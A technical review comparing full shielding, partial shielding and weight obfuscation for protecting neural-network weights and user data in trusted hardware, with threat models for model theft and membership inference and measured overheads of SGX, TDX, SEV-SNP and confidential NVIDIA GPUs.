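# Running neural networks in trusted hardware: full shielding, partial shielding and weight obfuscation compared

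## What is protected, from whom, and by which three designs?

Running a neural network in trusted hardware means executing it in a part of a computer that the computer's owner and operating system cannot read. This lets a company put a model on someone else's machine without handing over a copy. A neural network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their input by a large table of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the layers connect can copy the model. On ordinary hardware, that includes the owner of a phone with a speech recogniser on it, or a bank that runs a supplier's language model on its own servers.

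The trusted part of most processors is slow at neural network arithmetic, while the fast part, usually a graphics processor (GPU), is accessible to the machine's owner. Designers can keep the whole model in the trusted part, keep some of it there, or give the GPU disguised weights. Whether a design is good enough depends on who the attacker is and what they want.

### What a trusted execution environment does

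A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep the machine's operating system and owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The processor checks memory accesses and blocks outside software from reading or changing the enclave's contents, including the operating system, which can read everything on a normal machine. These checks don't stop someone who wires a probe to the memory chips, so many TEEs also encrypt data before it leaves the processor, using a key that stays inside the processor.

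A model's owner cannot inspect the customer's machine, so they use attestation to check that the enclave runs the code they wrote rather than a modified version that outputs the weights. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded code (a cryptographic hash) and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The owner checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

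Products differ in where they put the enclave (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *TEESlice*, 2024). Intel SGX makes it part of an ordinary program's address space. AMD SEV, Intel TDX and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Arm TrustZone, common in phones, sets up a separate secure system beside the normal one. It splits memory into a normal and a secure part, and normal software reaches the secure side through a special instruction, the secure monitor call (*TensorShield*, 2025). TrustZone's basic design relies on access control and leaves memory encryption to the chip maker.

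Most studies of protected models assume that the TEE itself is secure. Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and exclude side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access patterns and similar traces. They also exclude attacks through voltage or electromagnetic emissions, although they count maintenance staff with physical access among the adversaries a TEE should resist. Security claims that rest on this assumption therefore apply to the design around the enclave, and they hold only to the extent that the enclave is secure.

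### The device owner and the cloud operator

In the device-owner setting, a company deploys its model on hardware that a customer holds. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) gives smartphone applications and autonomous driving systems as examples. The customer can scan the machine's memory, unpack the installation package and monitor the bus that carries data between chips. Most of the work on partial shielding and weight obfuscation treats this customer as the attacker. Both *Game of Arrows* and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assume the customer is "honest-but-curious", meaning one who runs the software as designed but records whatever leaves the enclave and tries to rebuild the model from it.

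The secrets to protect are the weights and, through them, the private data on which the company trained the model, but not the customer's own prompts and photographs. Intermediate results also need protection because they can reveal the weights. A layer with weights W turns an input X into an output Y = XW. If W has 768 rows, an attacker who collects 768 linearly independent input rows and their true outputs can find W by solving linear equations, without reading the weights from memory. In the threat model of Zhou and colleagues, the true product XW therefore never leaves the TEE.

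A cloud operator has the same control over the machine, but the machine processes other people's prompts and documents, which must also be kept secret. If a model company rents the machine, the operator could read both the model and the users' data, so both need protection. If the operator supplies the model, only the users' data needs protection. Wang and colleagues describe this second case, in which the operator follows the protocol, may read the weights, and tries to recover what users sent.

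A design made for one setting can be useless in the other. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) surveys systems that divide a network between a TEE and a GPU, but sets aside three of them (Slalom, DarKnight and GINN) because they cannot defend a model against theft. Slalom, for instance, hides the data it sends to the GPU but leaves the weights visible. This is sensible when the server's operator already knows the weights, but it does not protect them from a device owner who wants them.

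### What the attacker tries to do

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like any customer of an online service. Nearly every design is meant to limit a white-box attacker to black-box access.

Model stealing means building a copy, called a surrogate model, that does what the protected model does, whether or not its weights are identical. A white-box attacker starts the surrogate from whatever weights are exposed, then trains it briefly on a few of the protected model's answers to fill the gaps. A black-box attacker has to train the surrogate from answers alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, the black-box route usually takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a less accurate copy, while the white-box route takes a negligible number of queries.

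Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on its own patients, correctly identifying a member reveals that the person was a patient there. The attack exploits the fact that models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues first steal a surrogate, then train a small classifier that takes the surrogate's confidence score for a record and outputs "member" or "non-member". They test on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right half the time. An attacker with white-box access can also use internal evidence such as the network's activations and gradients (how the model's error would change with each weight).

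### Why black-box access is the ceiling

Shielding cannot make a model more secure than black-box access does, because users must still receive the model's outputs. Even if a model never leaves its owner's data centre, anyone allowed to query it can use the outputs to train a surrogate. Wang and colleagues therefore define the defender's task as removing the extra leakage that comes from putting the model on the customer's device, and they treat a model wholly inside the TEE as the upper bound on security.

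The height of this ceiling depends on what the model returns. Zhang and colleagues assume that it returns only a label ("cat", "spam"), without confidence scores. To support this assumption, they checked the three most downloaded Android applications for each of eight common tasks and found that all 24 returned only the label. A chatbot returns whole sentences, which give a thief much more information per query than a label does. The studies of language models do not really test that case, since Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both measure theft on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the content of an image.

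Zhang and colleagues compare defences by relative attack accuracy, which is the surrogate's accuracy divided by the accuracy that an attacker reaches with black-box access alone. For example, if black-box attackers get a surrogate that is right 20% of the time, and attackers who also read the GPU's memory get one that is right 80% of the time, the relative attack accuracy is 4.00×. A value of 1.00× means that nothing extra leaked.

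The ratio's maximum depends on the baseline. It is 5.00× when black-box accuracy is 20%, but only 1.67× when black-box accuracy is 60%. Membership inference has a 50% baseline, so its ratio cannot exceed 2.00×. A ratio of 1.6× may therefore mean a nearly complete theft on one set of tasks and a modest leak on another, and figures from different studies can be compared only alongside their baselines. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy comes within five percentage points of the protected model's.

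### The public base model and the 1% limit

Recent studies mostly assume that the company built the protected model by taking a public pre-trained network, the base model, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on its own data. Wang and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that training from scratch is prohibitively expensive and that a general model needs to be adapted to a particular task. The attacker can identify the base model with known fingerprinting techniques and then download it. This reveals the arrangement of the layers and the weights from which fine-tuning started. Older evaluations in which the attacker had no base model therefore assumed a much weaker attacker.

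The same studies limit the attacker's labelled data to less than 1% of the size of the training set. Without this limit, an attacker could collect enough answers to train a good surrogate by the black-box route, and the experiment would no longer measure what the exposed weights contribute. The black-box baseline gets the same amount of data and also the public base model, so any gap between the two attackers comes from what the design exposes outside the TEE.

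Both assumptions limit what can be concluded from the results. CIFAR-10, one of the image collections that Zhang and colleagues use, has 50,000 training images, so 1% is 500 labelled examples, far fewer than the tens of thousands of queries they say black-box theft usually takes. The measured ceiling is therefore the accuracy of an attacker with little data, and a model whose defence reaches 1.00× may still be stolen by a customer who makes many queries. The usual threat model also excludes a company that trains its own base model and never publishes it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest that weaker disguises may suffice there.

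### Where the arithmetic is

Nearly all language models today are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks that each contain an attention module and a feed-forward module. Wang and colleagues sort the operations in a block into three groups. Weight multiplications, which multiply the input by the model's weights, make up about 66% of the operations. Attention products, which multiply together data computed from the tokens (pieces of text), make up about 25%. The rest, including activation functions and normalisation, makes up less than 8%.

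These shares are not constant, because the groups grow at different rates. Let n be the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and l the number of tokens. With the usual feed-forward module, whose middle is four times as wide as the model, a block performs 12n² weight multiplications per token: 4n² in the attention module and 8n² in the feed-forward one. The attention products add 2nl per token, so their ratio to the weight multiplications is l/(6n). For BERT-Base, an early language model from Google with n = 768, attention products make up just under 3% of the total at 128 tokens and about 47% at 4,096. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) reports measured shares of 3% and 46%. A split of 66 to 25 corresponds to a text of about 1,750 tokens at this width. Shorter inputs and wider models shift the balance further towards the weights.

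At ordinary lengths, the conclusion still holds after the correction. Most of the work is plain matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) points out that processor enclaves do it slowly. A TEE that handled only the remaining operations would do less than a tenth of the arithmetic. Image networks divide similarly into convolutions, which are also multiplications by weights, and simple non-linear steps between them.

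Matrix multiplication is also attractive to send out because it is linear. Adding a known matrix M to the weights changes the output for input X by exactly XM, which can be subtracted afterwards. Activation functions have no such simple correction. However, the weight multiplications, which one would most like to send out, contain all the valuable weights, so sending them out exposes the model. The attention products contain no weights, but they contain intermediate results, which must be hidden for the reasons given above.

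### One layer under three designs

A single layer of BERT-Base with a 768 × 768 weight matrix W has 589,824 weights. For an input of 128 tokens, the layer performs about 75.5 million multiplications.

Under full shielding, all of the model's weights and computation stay inside the trusted boundary. The TEE holds W, does the 75.5 million multiplications itself, and sends nothing to an ordinary GPU. The host machine passes in a request and gets back an answer. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes this as the earliest approach. Full shielding reaches the black-box ceiling by construction, provided that the enclave is not breached. A confidential GPU has its own isolation and attestation, so the trusted boundary can be extended to include it.

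Partial shielding keeps selected layers, weights or slices in the TEE and runs the rest in the clear on the untrusted side, meaning everything on the machine outside the trusted boundary. If the designer shields whole layers, for example the last few, the GPU receives either none of W or all 589,824 of its true values. If the designer shields individual weights, for example the largest 1% (about 5,900), the GPU receives the other 99% unchanged, with gaps where the shielded weights were. In another variant, the TEE holds small, separately trained slices, and the GPU holds a large, publicly downloadable matrix. All these variants leave the exposed part undisguised and assume that it is of little use to a thief.

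With weight obfuscation, the untrusted side computes with transformed weights and the TEE corrects the results with a secret key. In the procedure Zhou and colleagues describe for one layer, the TEE sends the GPU a disguised matrix W̃, the GPU computes and returns XW̃, and the TEE converts this to XW. A simple disguise multiplies each of W's 768 columns by its own secret number and then shuffles the columns into a secret order. To recover XW, the TEE puts the columns of the result back in order and divides each by its secret number. For 128 tokens this takes 98,304 divisions, one for every 768 multiplications on the GPU. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, ShadowNet, an early system of this type, works in the same general way. It sends transformed weights to the accelerator and keeps the non-linear steps and the recovery in the TEE.

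The literature does not always separate these last two designs. Zhang and colleagues list ShadowNet among their partition schemes, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* treats obfuscation as the more sophisticated form of partial execution. The difference matters greatly to an attacker because partial shielding puts the true weights on the GPU, while obfuscation puts altered ones there. Obfuscation also lets the model owner change how the weights are altered. Many systems refresh the key every few rounds so that no version of W̃ stays in use for long. A device owner who records everything will then collect several altered versions of the same 589,824 weights.

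## How slow is a model that runs wholly inside a processor enclave?

Full shielding gives a thief only black-box access, so the main argument for the other two designs is that full shielding is slow. Zhang and colleagues report that it increases latency by up to 50 times and conclude that running a whole model in an enclave is impractical on users' devices. They took that figure from the 2018 paper on Slalom, and enclaves have changed a good deal since then. The figure also combines the slowdown from not using a GPU with the slowdown from the enclave itself.

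### An enclave and a GPU in the same desktop

Li and colleagues measured both losses on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. They ran five image networks wholly inside SGX with all its hardware protections on, then on the same processor outside the enclave, and finally on the unprotected GPU. The first three columns of figures give each network's throughput in images per second, averaged over ten runs. The other columns are ratios calculated from these throughputs.

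| Network | Inside SGX | Processor, unshielded | GPU, unshielded | Loss from the enclave | Loss from having no GPU | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 60.97 | 495.27 | 9.3× | 8.1× | 75.5× |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 79.54 | 288.56 | 10.4× | 3.6× | 37.6× |
| ResNet34 | 3.74 | 45.52 | 101.51 | 12.2× | 2.2× | 27.1× |
| VGG16 | 1.55 | 11.22 | 103.10 | 7.2× | 9.2× | 66.5× |
| VGG19 | 1.27 | 9.42 | 83.59 | 7.4× | 8.9× | 65.8× |

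VGG16 takes about 645 milliseconds per image in the enclave and just under 10 on the GPU. Li and colleagues treat 30 images per second as the minimum for a real-time service. None of the five networks reaches a third of that rate inside SGX, but three of them reach the full rate on the unshielded processor alone. For the two ResNets, the enclave slows inference far more than the lack of a GPU does.

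The enclave column probably overstates how much the security hardware itself slows the model. Li and colleagues explain that memory and processor cores were limited for the enclave program but not for the unshielded one.

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison in *Occlumency*. They adapted Caffe, a widely used deep-learning framework, to run inside SGX, then used it to run eight image networks inside and outside the enclave on the same machine. The networks ran 6.4 times slower inside the enclave, a little below the range in the table.

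### Four causes of the slowdown

SGX's protection ends at the edge of the processor, so an enclave that keeps everything secret has to do all the arithmetic on processor cores, without a GPU. The slowdown depends on the network. Lee and colleagues compared an unprotected Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU, with an enclave program they had already optimised. The GPU was about 18 times faster on GoogLeNet and the ResNets, and about 125 times faster on AlexNet and the VGG networks. A GPU can also process many images in one batch, but the enclave had too little memory to do this.

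**Limited secure memory and paging.** The SGX processors in these studies reserve 128 MB of memory for enclaves. About 90 MB of this, called the enclave page cache, holds code and data, and the rest holds records that the encryption hardware needs. AlexNet needs about 260 MB and VGG16 about 1 GB. Even GoogLeNet, a model designed for phones, needs slightly more than 90 MB.

When the cache is full, Linux moves pages (small fixed-size blocks of memory) out to ordinary memory and fetches them back later. SGX encrypts each page on the way out, then decrypts and checks it on the way in. This works badly for neural networks because they use their layers in a fixed order. By the time the first layer is needed again for the next image, the later layers have usually pushed it out. On Windows, SGX had no paging, so models above the limit could not run.

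Data that fits in secure memory still has to pass through an encryption unit whenever it moves between the processor and the memory chips, which adds delay. The delay matters most when a program does little arithmetic on each byte it reads, so a layer that uses each weight once slows down more than a convolution, which applies the same few weights across an image.

**Entering and leaving.** An SGX program has to leave the enclave whenever it needs the operating system, for example to read a file. At each exit the processor saves the enclave's state and invalidates its caches (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025), so the program runs slowly for a while after it returns. Lee and colleagues blocked all system calls in the libraries they used and wrote replacements. These and their other changes came to 12,805 lines of new or altered code. Library operating systems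 such as Gramine, which sit between the program and the host, now do much of this work and handle some system calls without leaving the enclave. A fully shielded model can, in principle, enter once per request and stay inside until the answer is ready, so this is usually the smallest of the four sources of delay.

### Loading a network one layer at a time

Occlumency avoids paging by loading weights in the order the network needs them, which the programmer can specify in advance but the operating system cannot predict. It keeps all the weights in ordinary memory. One thread copies the next layer into a small buffer inside the enclave, a second checks it against a fingerprint stored in the enclave, and a third computes the layer and frees the space. The threads work on different layers at the same time, which cuts latency by 17.5% compared with running the steps in sequence. If a layer is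 too large for the buffer, the program splits the layer's matrix into blocks and multiplies them one after another.

Weights are only part of the memory problem. Deep-learning frameworks speed up a convolution by copying overlapping patches of the image into one large matrix, and with the 3 × 3 filters of VGG16 most values appear nine times. One layer of VGG16 needs about 116 MB for this step alone. Lee and colleagues cut the input matrix I and the filter matrix K into matching pieces, and used the fact that the full product is the sum of the partial ones:

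O = I₁K₁ + I₂K₂ + … + IₙKₙ

The program keeps doubling the number of pieces until each needs less than 32 MB, and uses the same memory for every piece. It also deletes each layer's output as soon as no later layer needs it.

These changes made inference 3.6 times faster than it was with paging. The enclave now took 1.72 times as long as the unprotected program, down from 6.4 times, so most of the original slowdown came from running large networks in a small memory. The remaining overhead ranged from 22% for GoogLeNet to 113% among the networks with large fully connected layers, whose many weights take a long time to copy into the enclave.

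A company that wants to hide its model cannot use this result directly, because Occlumency leaves the weights unencrypted in ordinary memory, where the machine's owner can copy them. Lee and colleagues built it to protect the photographs and recordings that users send to a cloud operator running public models. If the weights must stay secret, they fall back on loading the whole model into the enclave and accepting the slowdown from paging. Keeping encrypted weights outside the enclave and decrypting each layer as it is loaded would presumably be slower than Occlumency but faster than paging.

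### Seven billion weights and 128 MB

The mismatch is much worse for language models. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) gives 128 MB as the typical cap on secure memory in edge devices. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights occupies 14 GB, about 109 times that cap. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces this to 3.5 GB, still about 27 times the cap. If only 90 MB is usable, the ratios rise to 156 and 39.

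Loading a language model layer by layer doesn't help much, because the model uses nearly all its weights for every token it generates. If an enclave could load and decrypt 10 GB per second, a model with 7 billion parameters would still spend 1.4 seconds per token on moving 16-bit weights, or 0.35 seconds with 4-bit weights, before doing any arithmetic.

Each block is also too large for the 90 MB of secure memory. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks of roughly 200 million weights each. One block takes about 400 MB at 16 bits per weight and 100 MB at 4 bits. For each token it has processed, the model also stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers per block to avoid recomputing them. At 16 bits per number, these vectors take about half a megabyte per token across all blocks, so a text of about 170 tokens would fill the secure memory even without any weights.

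### Language models in virtual-machine enclaves

Server processors have largely removed the memory limit. According to *OTRO* (2026), a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP has no fixed enclave size and can use several terabytes. Other overheads remain in a new form. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) tested both technologies on recent server processors and found that handing control from the virtual machine to the host is slow. In the worst case, a program that repeatedly slept and woke took 431% more processing time, though making the virtual machine poll for work instead of sleeping could reduce this. First-time memory allocation took up to 92% longer, and heavy network traffic lost up to 60% of its speed because the data had to pass through an unprotected staging area.

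A language model mostly avoids these overheads because it allocates its memory once, computes for long stretches and outputs little text. Chrapek and colleagues ran complete Llama 2 models in SGX and TDX on a server with two 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processors, and compared their performance with unprotected runs on the same machine. With inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 128, on one processor, SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% overhead and TDX added 5.5% to 10.7%. An ordinary, unprotected virtual machine added 1.8% to 5.4%, so virtualisation accounts for about half of TDX's overhead. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%.

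SGX's good performance here also indicates how much the small memory mattered in the earlier studies. The basic mechanism is the same, but Chrapek and colleagues could use a much larger enclave page cache.

Most of the remaining overhead comes from memory encryption, and this overhead falls when the processor does more arithmetic per byte it reads. In a batch of 64 requests, the machine reads each weight from encrypted memory once and uses it for all 64 requests instead of just one. At that batch size, TDX's throughput overhead fell to 2% with 16-bit weights. Longer inputs also reduced the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the stored vectors for earlier tokens took up so much memory that reading them dominated the workload, and the overhead rose again.

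Configuration can easily undo these results:

- **Two processors.** When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over both processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors, but the larger problem is that the drivers ignore instructions about which processor's memory to use. Llama 2 70B did not fit in the memory of one processor, and it missed the target of 200 milliseconds per token, roughly the pace of human reading.
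- **Matrix hardware.** Recent Xeon processors contain a unit for matrix multiplication, called AMX. With AMX off, latency for 8-bit models rose by up to 1,700%, because the software had no efficient alternative.
- **Disk encryption.** TDX protects memory but not the disk. The owner has to encrypt the file system separately, or the host could read the weights from the stored file.

*Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025) reports speeds in tokens per second for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The tests ran on the same type of Xeon processor, and the TDX machine had 32 cores and 100 GB of memory.

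| Model size | TDX (tokens/s) | Processor without TDX | GPU, unprotected | GPU's lead over TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.67 | 10.25 | 202.88 | 7.9× |
| 7 billion | 6.42 | 8.53 | 117.02 | 18.2× |
| 14 billion | 3.44 | 7.13 | 69.14 | 20.1× |

The second column is a poor baseline because it shows the smallest model running 2.5 times faster with protection than without it, and encryption cannot speed up a processor. Dong and Wang suggest that TDX uses the processor more efficiently, but the unprotected runs were in a software container with its own settings, so a difference in configuration is more likely. Chrapek and colleagues' figures are better evidence of how much TDX itself slows a model. The comparison with the GPU is also more informative, since the GPU's lead of 8 to 20 times is too large for such differences to explain. Extra cores would not close that gap. A TDX machine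 with 62 cores ran the smallest and largest models at almost the same speeds as one with 32, which suggests that memory was the bottleneck.

The evidence for AMD's SEV-SNP is more indirect. *Parma* (2023) reported a 26% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's Triton inference server. More recent measurements are lower, but they cover different workloads. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found a loss below 3% for an in-memory database. In *A Reproducible Evaluation of Confidential Computing for AI Inference in Public Clouds*, Foschine, Takazono and colleagues tested a model that turns documents into vectors for search, using small rented machines at Google Cloud. Throughput was 11.5% to 13.1% higher with SEV-SNP on than with it off, and 4.8% to 5.9% higher with TDX on. They do not claim that the protection speeds anything up. They did not repeat their measurements and could not control which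 physical machine they got, so the safest reading is that any loss was too small to distinguish from noise. None of these tests involved generating text. Chrapek and colleagues expect AMD's overheads to be close to TDX's because the two rely on similar mechanisms.

### Where "50 times slower" still applies

A 50-fold slowdown is far too high an estimate for the enclave in a current server processor. A well-configured language model loses roughly 5% to 10% of its speed on one processor, and perhaps a quarter on two. Nearly all of the remaining slowdown comes from running without a GPU. Dong and Wang's 7-billion-parameter model produced about six tokens per second under TDX, which is enough for one person reading along but not for a busy service. The gap between processor and GPU should widen when many people use the model at once, because GPUs gain more from large batches. Li and colleagues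 defend partial shielding on similar grounds, arguing that although TDX offers far more protected memory than SGX did, a processor still cannot compute as fast as a GPU.

The old figure is more accurate for users' own devices. The five desktop networks were on average about 55 times slower in SGX than on the GPU, and Xiong and colleagues report a 112-fold slowdown for fully shielded inference on edge hardware.

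## Can the accelerator be placed inside the trusted boundary?

Full shielding is slow mainly because the GPU stays outside the enclave. NVIDIA changed this for data centres in 2023 by extending trusted execution to its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell generation also supports it. A language model on one of these confidential GPUs keeps all its weights inside the trusted boundary and loses about 1% to 40% of its throughput, depending mostly on the serving software. Phones have no equivalent hardware yet, but two research prototypes have brought a mobile chip's neural accelerator inside the boundary by other means.

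### From attestation to the first token

A confidential GPU works together with a virtual machine that Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP protects. The machine's operator still starts the virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it, but is not supposed to be able to read either. The process runs as follows:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode. As Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, explain, its secure boot process runs only authenticated firmware.
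2. The model's owner checks two signed reports. The processor's report covers the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's identity and firmware.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU open an encrypted session under SPDM, an industry standard that lets devices authenticate themselves and agree on keys. According to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates.
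4. The owner sends the key to the weights, and the virtual machine decrypts them in its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a staging area in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, and decrypts them on arrival.
5. The GPU computes on the decrypted weights in a protected region of its own memory. The driver's commands reach a control processor on the GPU through an encrypted channel, and the generated tokens return through a bounce buffer.

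Accounts differ on whether the data also stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that a firewall guards the protected region, whose contents are not encrypted byte by byte. Their account is more specific, and it fits their measurements, in which matrix multiplication on a Blackwell B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. If they are right, only access control keeps the weights on the GPU secret.

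### Why moving data costs more than computing

Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on the B300, without involving the processor in between. This took 7,038 milliseconds in confidential mode and 7,029 in normal mode. But copying data from the processor to the GPU slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second. The processor has to encrypt everything it sends, and NVIDIA's current software uses only one processor core per GPU for this. Asad and Grunseid found that one core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and that spreading the copying over 16 threads halved the speed.

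Once the weights are on the GPU, the number of crossings between the processor and the GPU matters much more than bandwidth. Each crossing adds a fixed delay, while a language model sends back only a few bytes per token. For every token, the processor launches many small GPU programs, called kernels. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per launch in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. When they served a 9-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, each step needed about 185 launches. At 12 extra microseconds each, these launches add about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, and throughput fell by a third.

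The slowdown can be reduced by recording the whole series of launches once, as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Without the recording, each step lost 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per launch, which indicates that the estimate of 12 microseconds is low.

Confidential mode also stops the processor and the GPU from working at the same time. Serving software normally copies one step's tokens back to the processor while the GPU begins the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program until it finishes, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, and lost 34% to 39% of throughput. They then moved the copying to a separate thread and made some smaller changes. With these changes,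 a 72-billion-parameter model ran within 0.6% of its normal speed at 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to a different operation, allocating a small piece of memory and copying it to the GPU. In their profile of vLLM on a B300, this took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32, and the 1,138 such calls account for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They rule out kernel launches as the cause. The difference in load probably explains much of the disagreement. Asad and Grunseid processed 8 requests at a time, while Yin and Wang processed 128. The 2.3 milliseconds that launches added at the smaller load are far too little to explain the 8.7 milliseconds per token lost at the larger one.

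The easiest fix doesn't depend on who is right. Yin and Wang used one command-line option to stop vLLM from trying to overlap copying with computation. Throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 for the unprotected model with overlap on.

The relative loss is larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the computation but not the crossings. With the same software and workload, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card, and about 26% on the B300.

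### Overheads by model, batch and text length

The most independent figures come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), a team at Mozilla. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, they rented an H100 from Google Cloud and ran two models with confidential mode on and off. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a percentage of throughput in confidential mode. As a percentage of throughput in normal mode, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

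| Study | GPU | Model and load | Throughput lost | Delay to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request | 6.9% | +19% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Phi-3 14B, one request | 4.6% | +18% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request | 8.8% | +21% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Mistral 7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | +22% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | +28% |
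| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 31B, 128 requests | 14.2% | not given |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 27.6% | not given |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests, standard software | 38.9% | +58% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests, modified software | about 3% | not given |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the overhead shrinks as models grow. Their 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable slowdown on the H100, but it took 400 milliseconds to generate each token, so a small fixed delay would not have been noticeable. Confidential mode added a similar delay per token to the two smaller models, about 0.6 and 0.7 milliseconds. The time the GPU spends on each step is therefore a better guide to the overhead than the number of weights. This also explains why Qwen3-30B-A3B slowed down more than Mistral 7B. It is a mixture-of-experts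 model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (about 3 billion here), so each step needs less arithmetic and the fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is also a mixture-of-experts model.

Larger batches spread a fixed overhead over more requests. For Llama 3.1 8B on the H100, the performance loss fell from 6.9% with one request at a time to 3.2% at full load. Batching does not help if the serving software stalls at every step, as the standard version of SGLang did. A protected machine is also likely to reach full capacity with fewer simultaneous requests. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Mozilla team's protected machine stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until 40.

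Text length made little difference on a single GPU. The loss for Llama 3.1 8B on the H100 fell only from 7.2% for texts of under 100 tokens to 6.7% for texts of 500 to 1,500 tokens. Text length matters more when several GPUs share a model, because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink, the direct connection between them, which reduces the link's bandwidth by 10% to 18%.

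The loss then depends on how the GPUs divide the work. Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax-M2.7's attention modules across pairs of GPUs, so the GPUs in each pair had to exchange intermediate results at every layer. With 256 tokens of output, the loss rose from 9.0% for a 4,000-token input to 14.5% for a 32,000-token input. They ran a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, with each GPU computing the attention for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range of input lengths.

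Longer answers also reduce the relative performance loss, because the GPUs exchange data for the whole prompt only once. In one series with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256 output tokens to 1.1% for 2,048. The 1.1% figure is too low, since another run of the same configuration gave 4.8%, and two sets of five runs gave 2.8% and 3.6%. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange.

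These figures assume that the weights stay on the GPU. A provider who keeps many models and loads them on demand incurs the transfer overhead on every load. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. Normal mode had 45% to 70% higher throughput, which means confidential mode lost 31% to 41%. Better loading software may narrow this gap. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a confidential B300 with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one that opens several encrypted channels in advance.

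### Availability and trust in the data centre

Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs on one machine type, under Intel TDX, according to the documentation that Wang, Waqas and Smith cite. The machine they rented has a single 80 GB GPU, which limits model size. A customer still has to build its own serving system inside the virtual machine and check the attestation reports.

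Larger models need several GPUs, which adds components that must be trusted. On Hopper, NVIDIA assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treats the links between them as private. On the B300, customers can share a machine, with each getting one, two, four or eight GPUs. The operator's software configures the switches that connect them, and Yin and Wang point out that attestation does not cover it. A customer can check that each GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but not where the switches send the traffic between GPUs. Spreading a model over several machines is harder still because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card.

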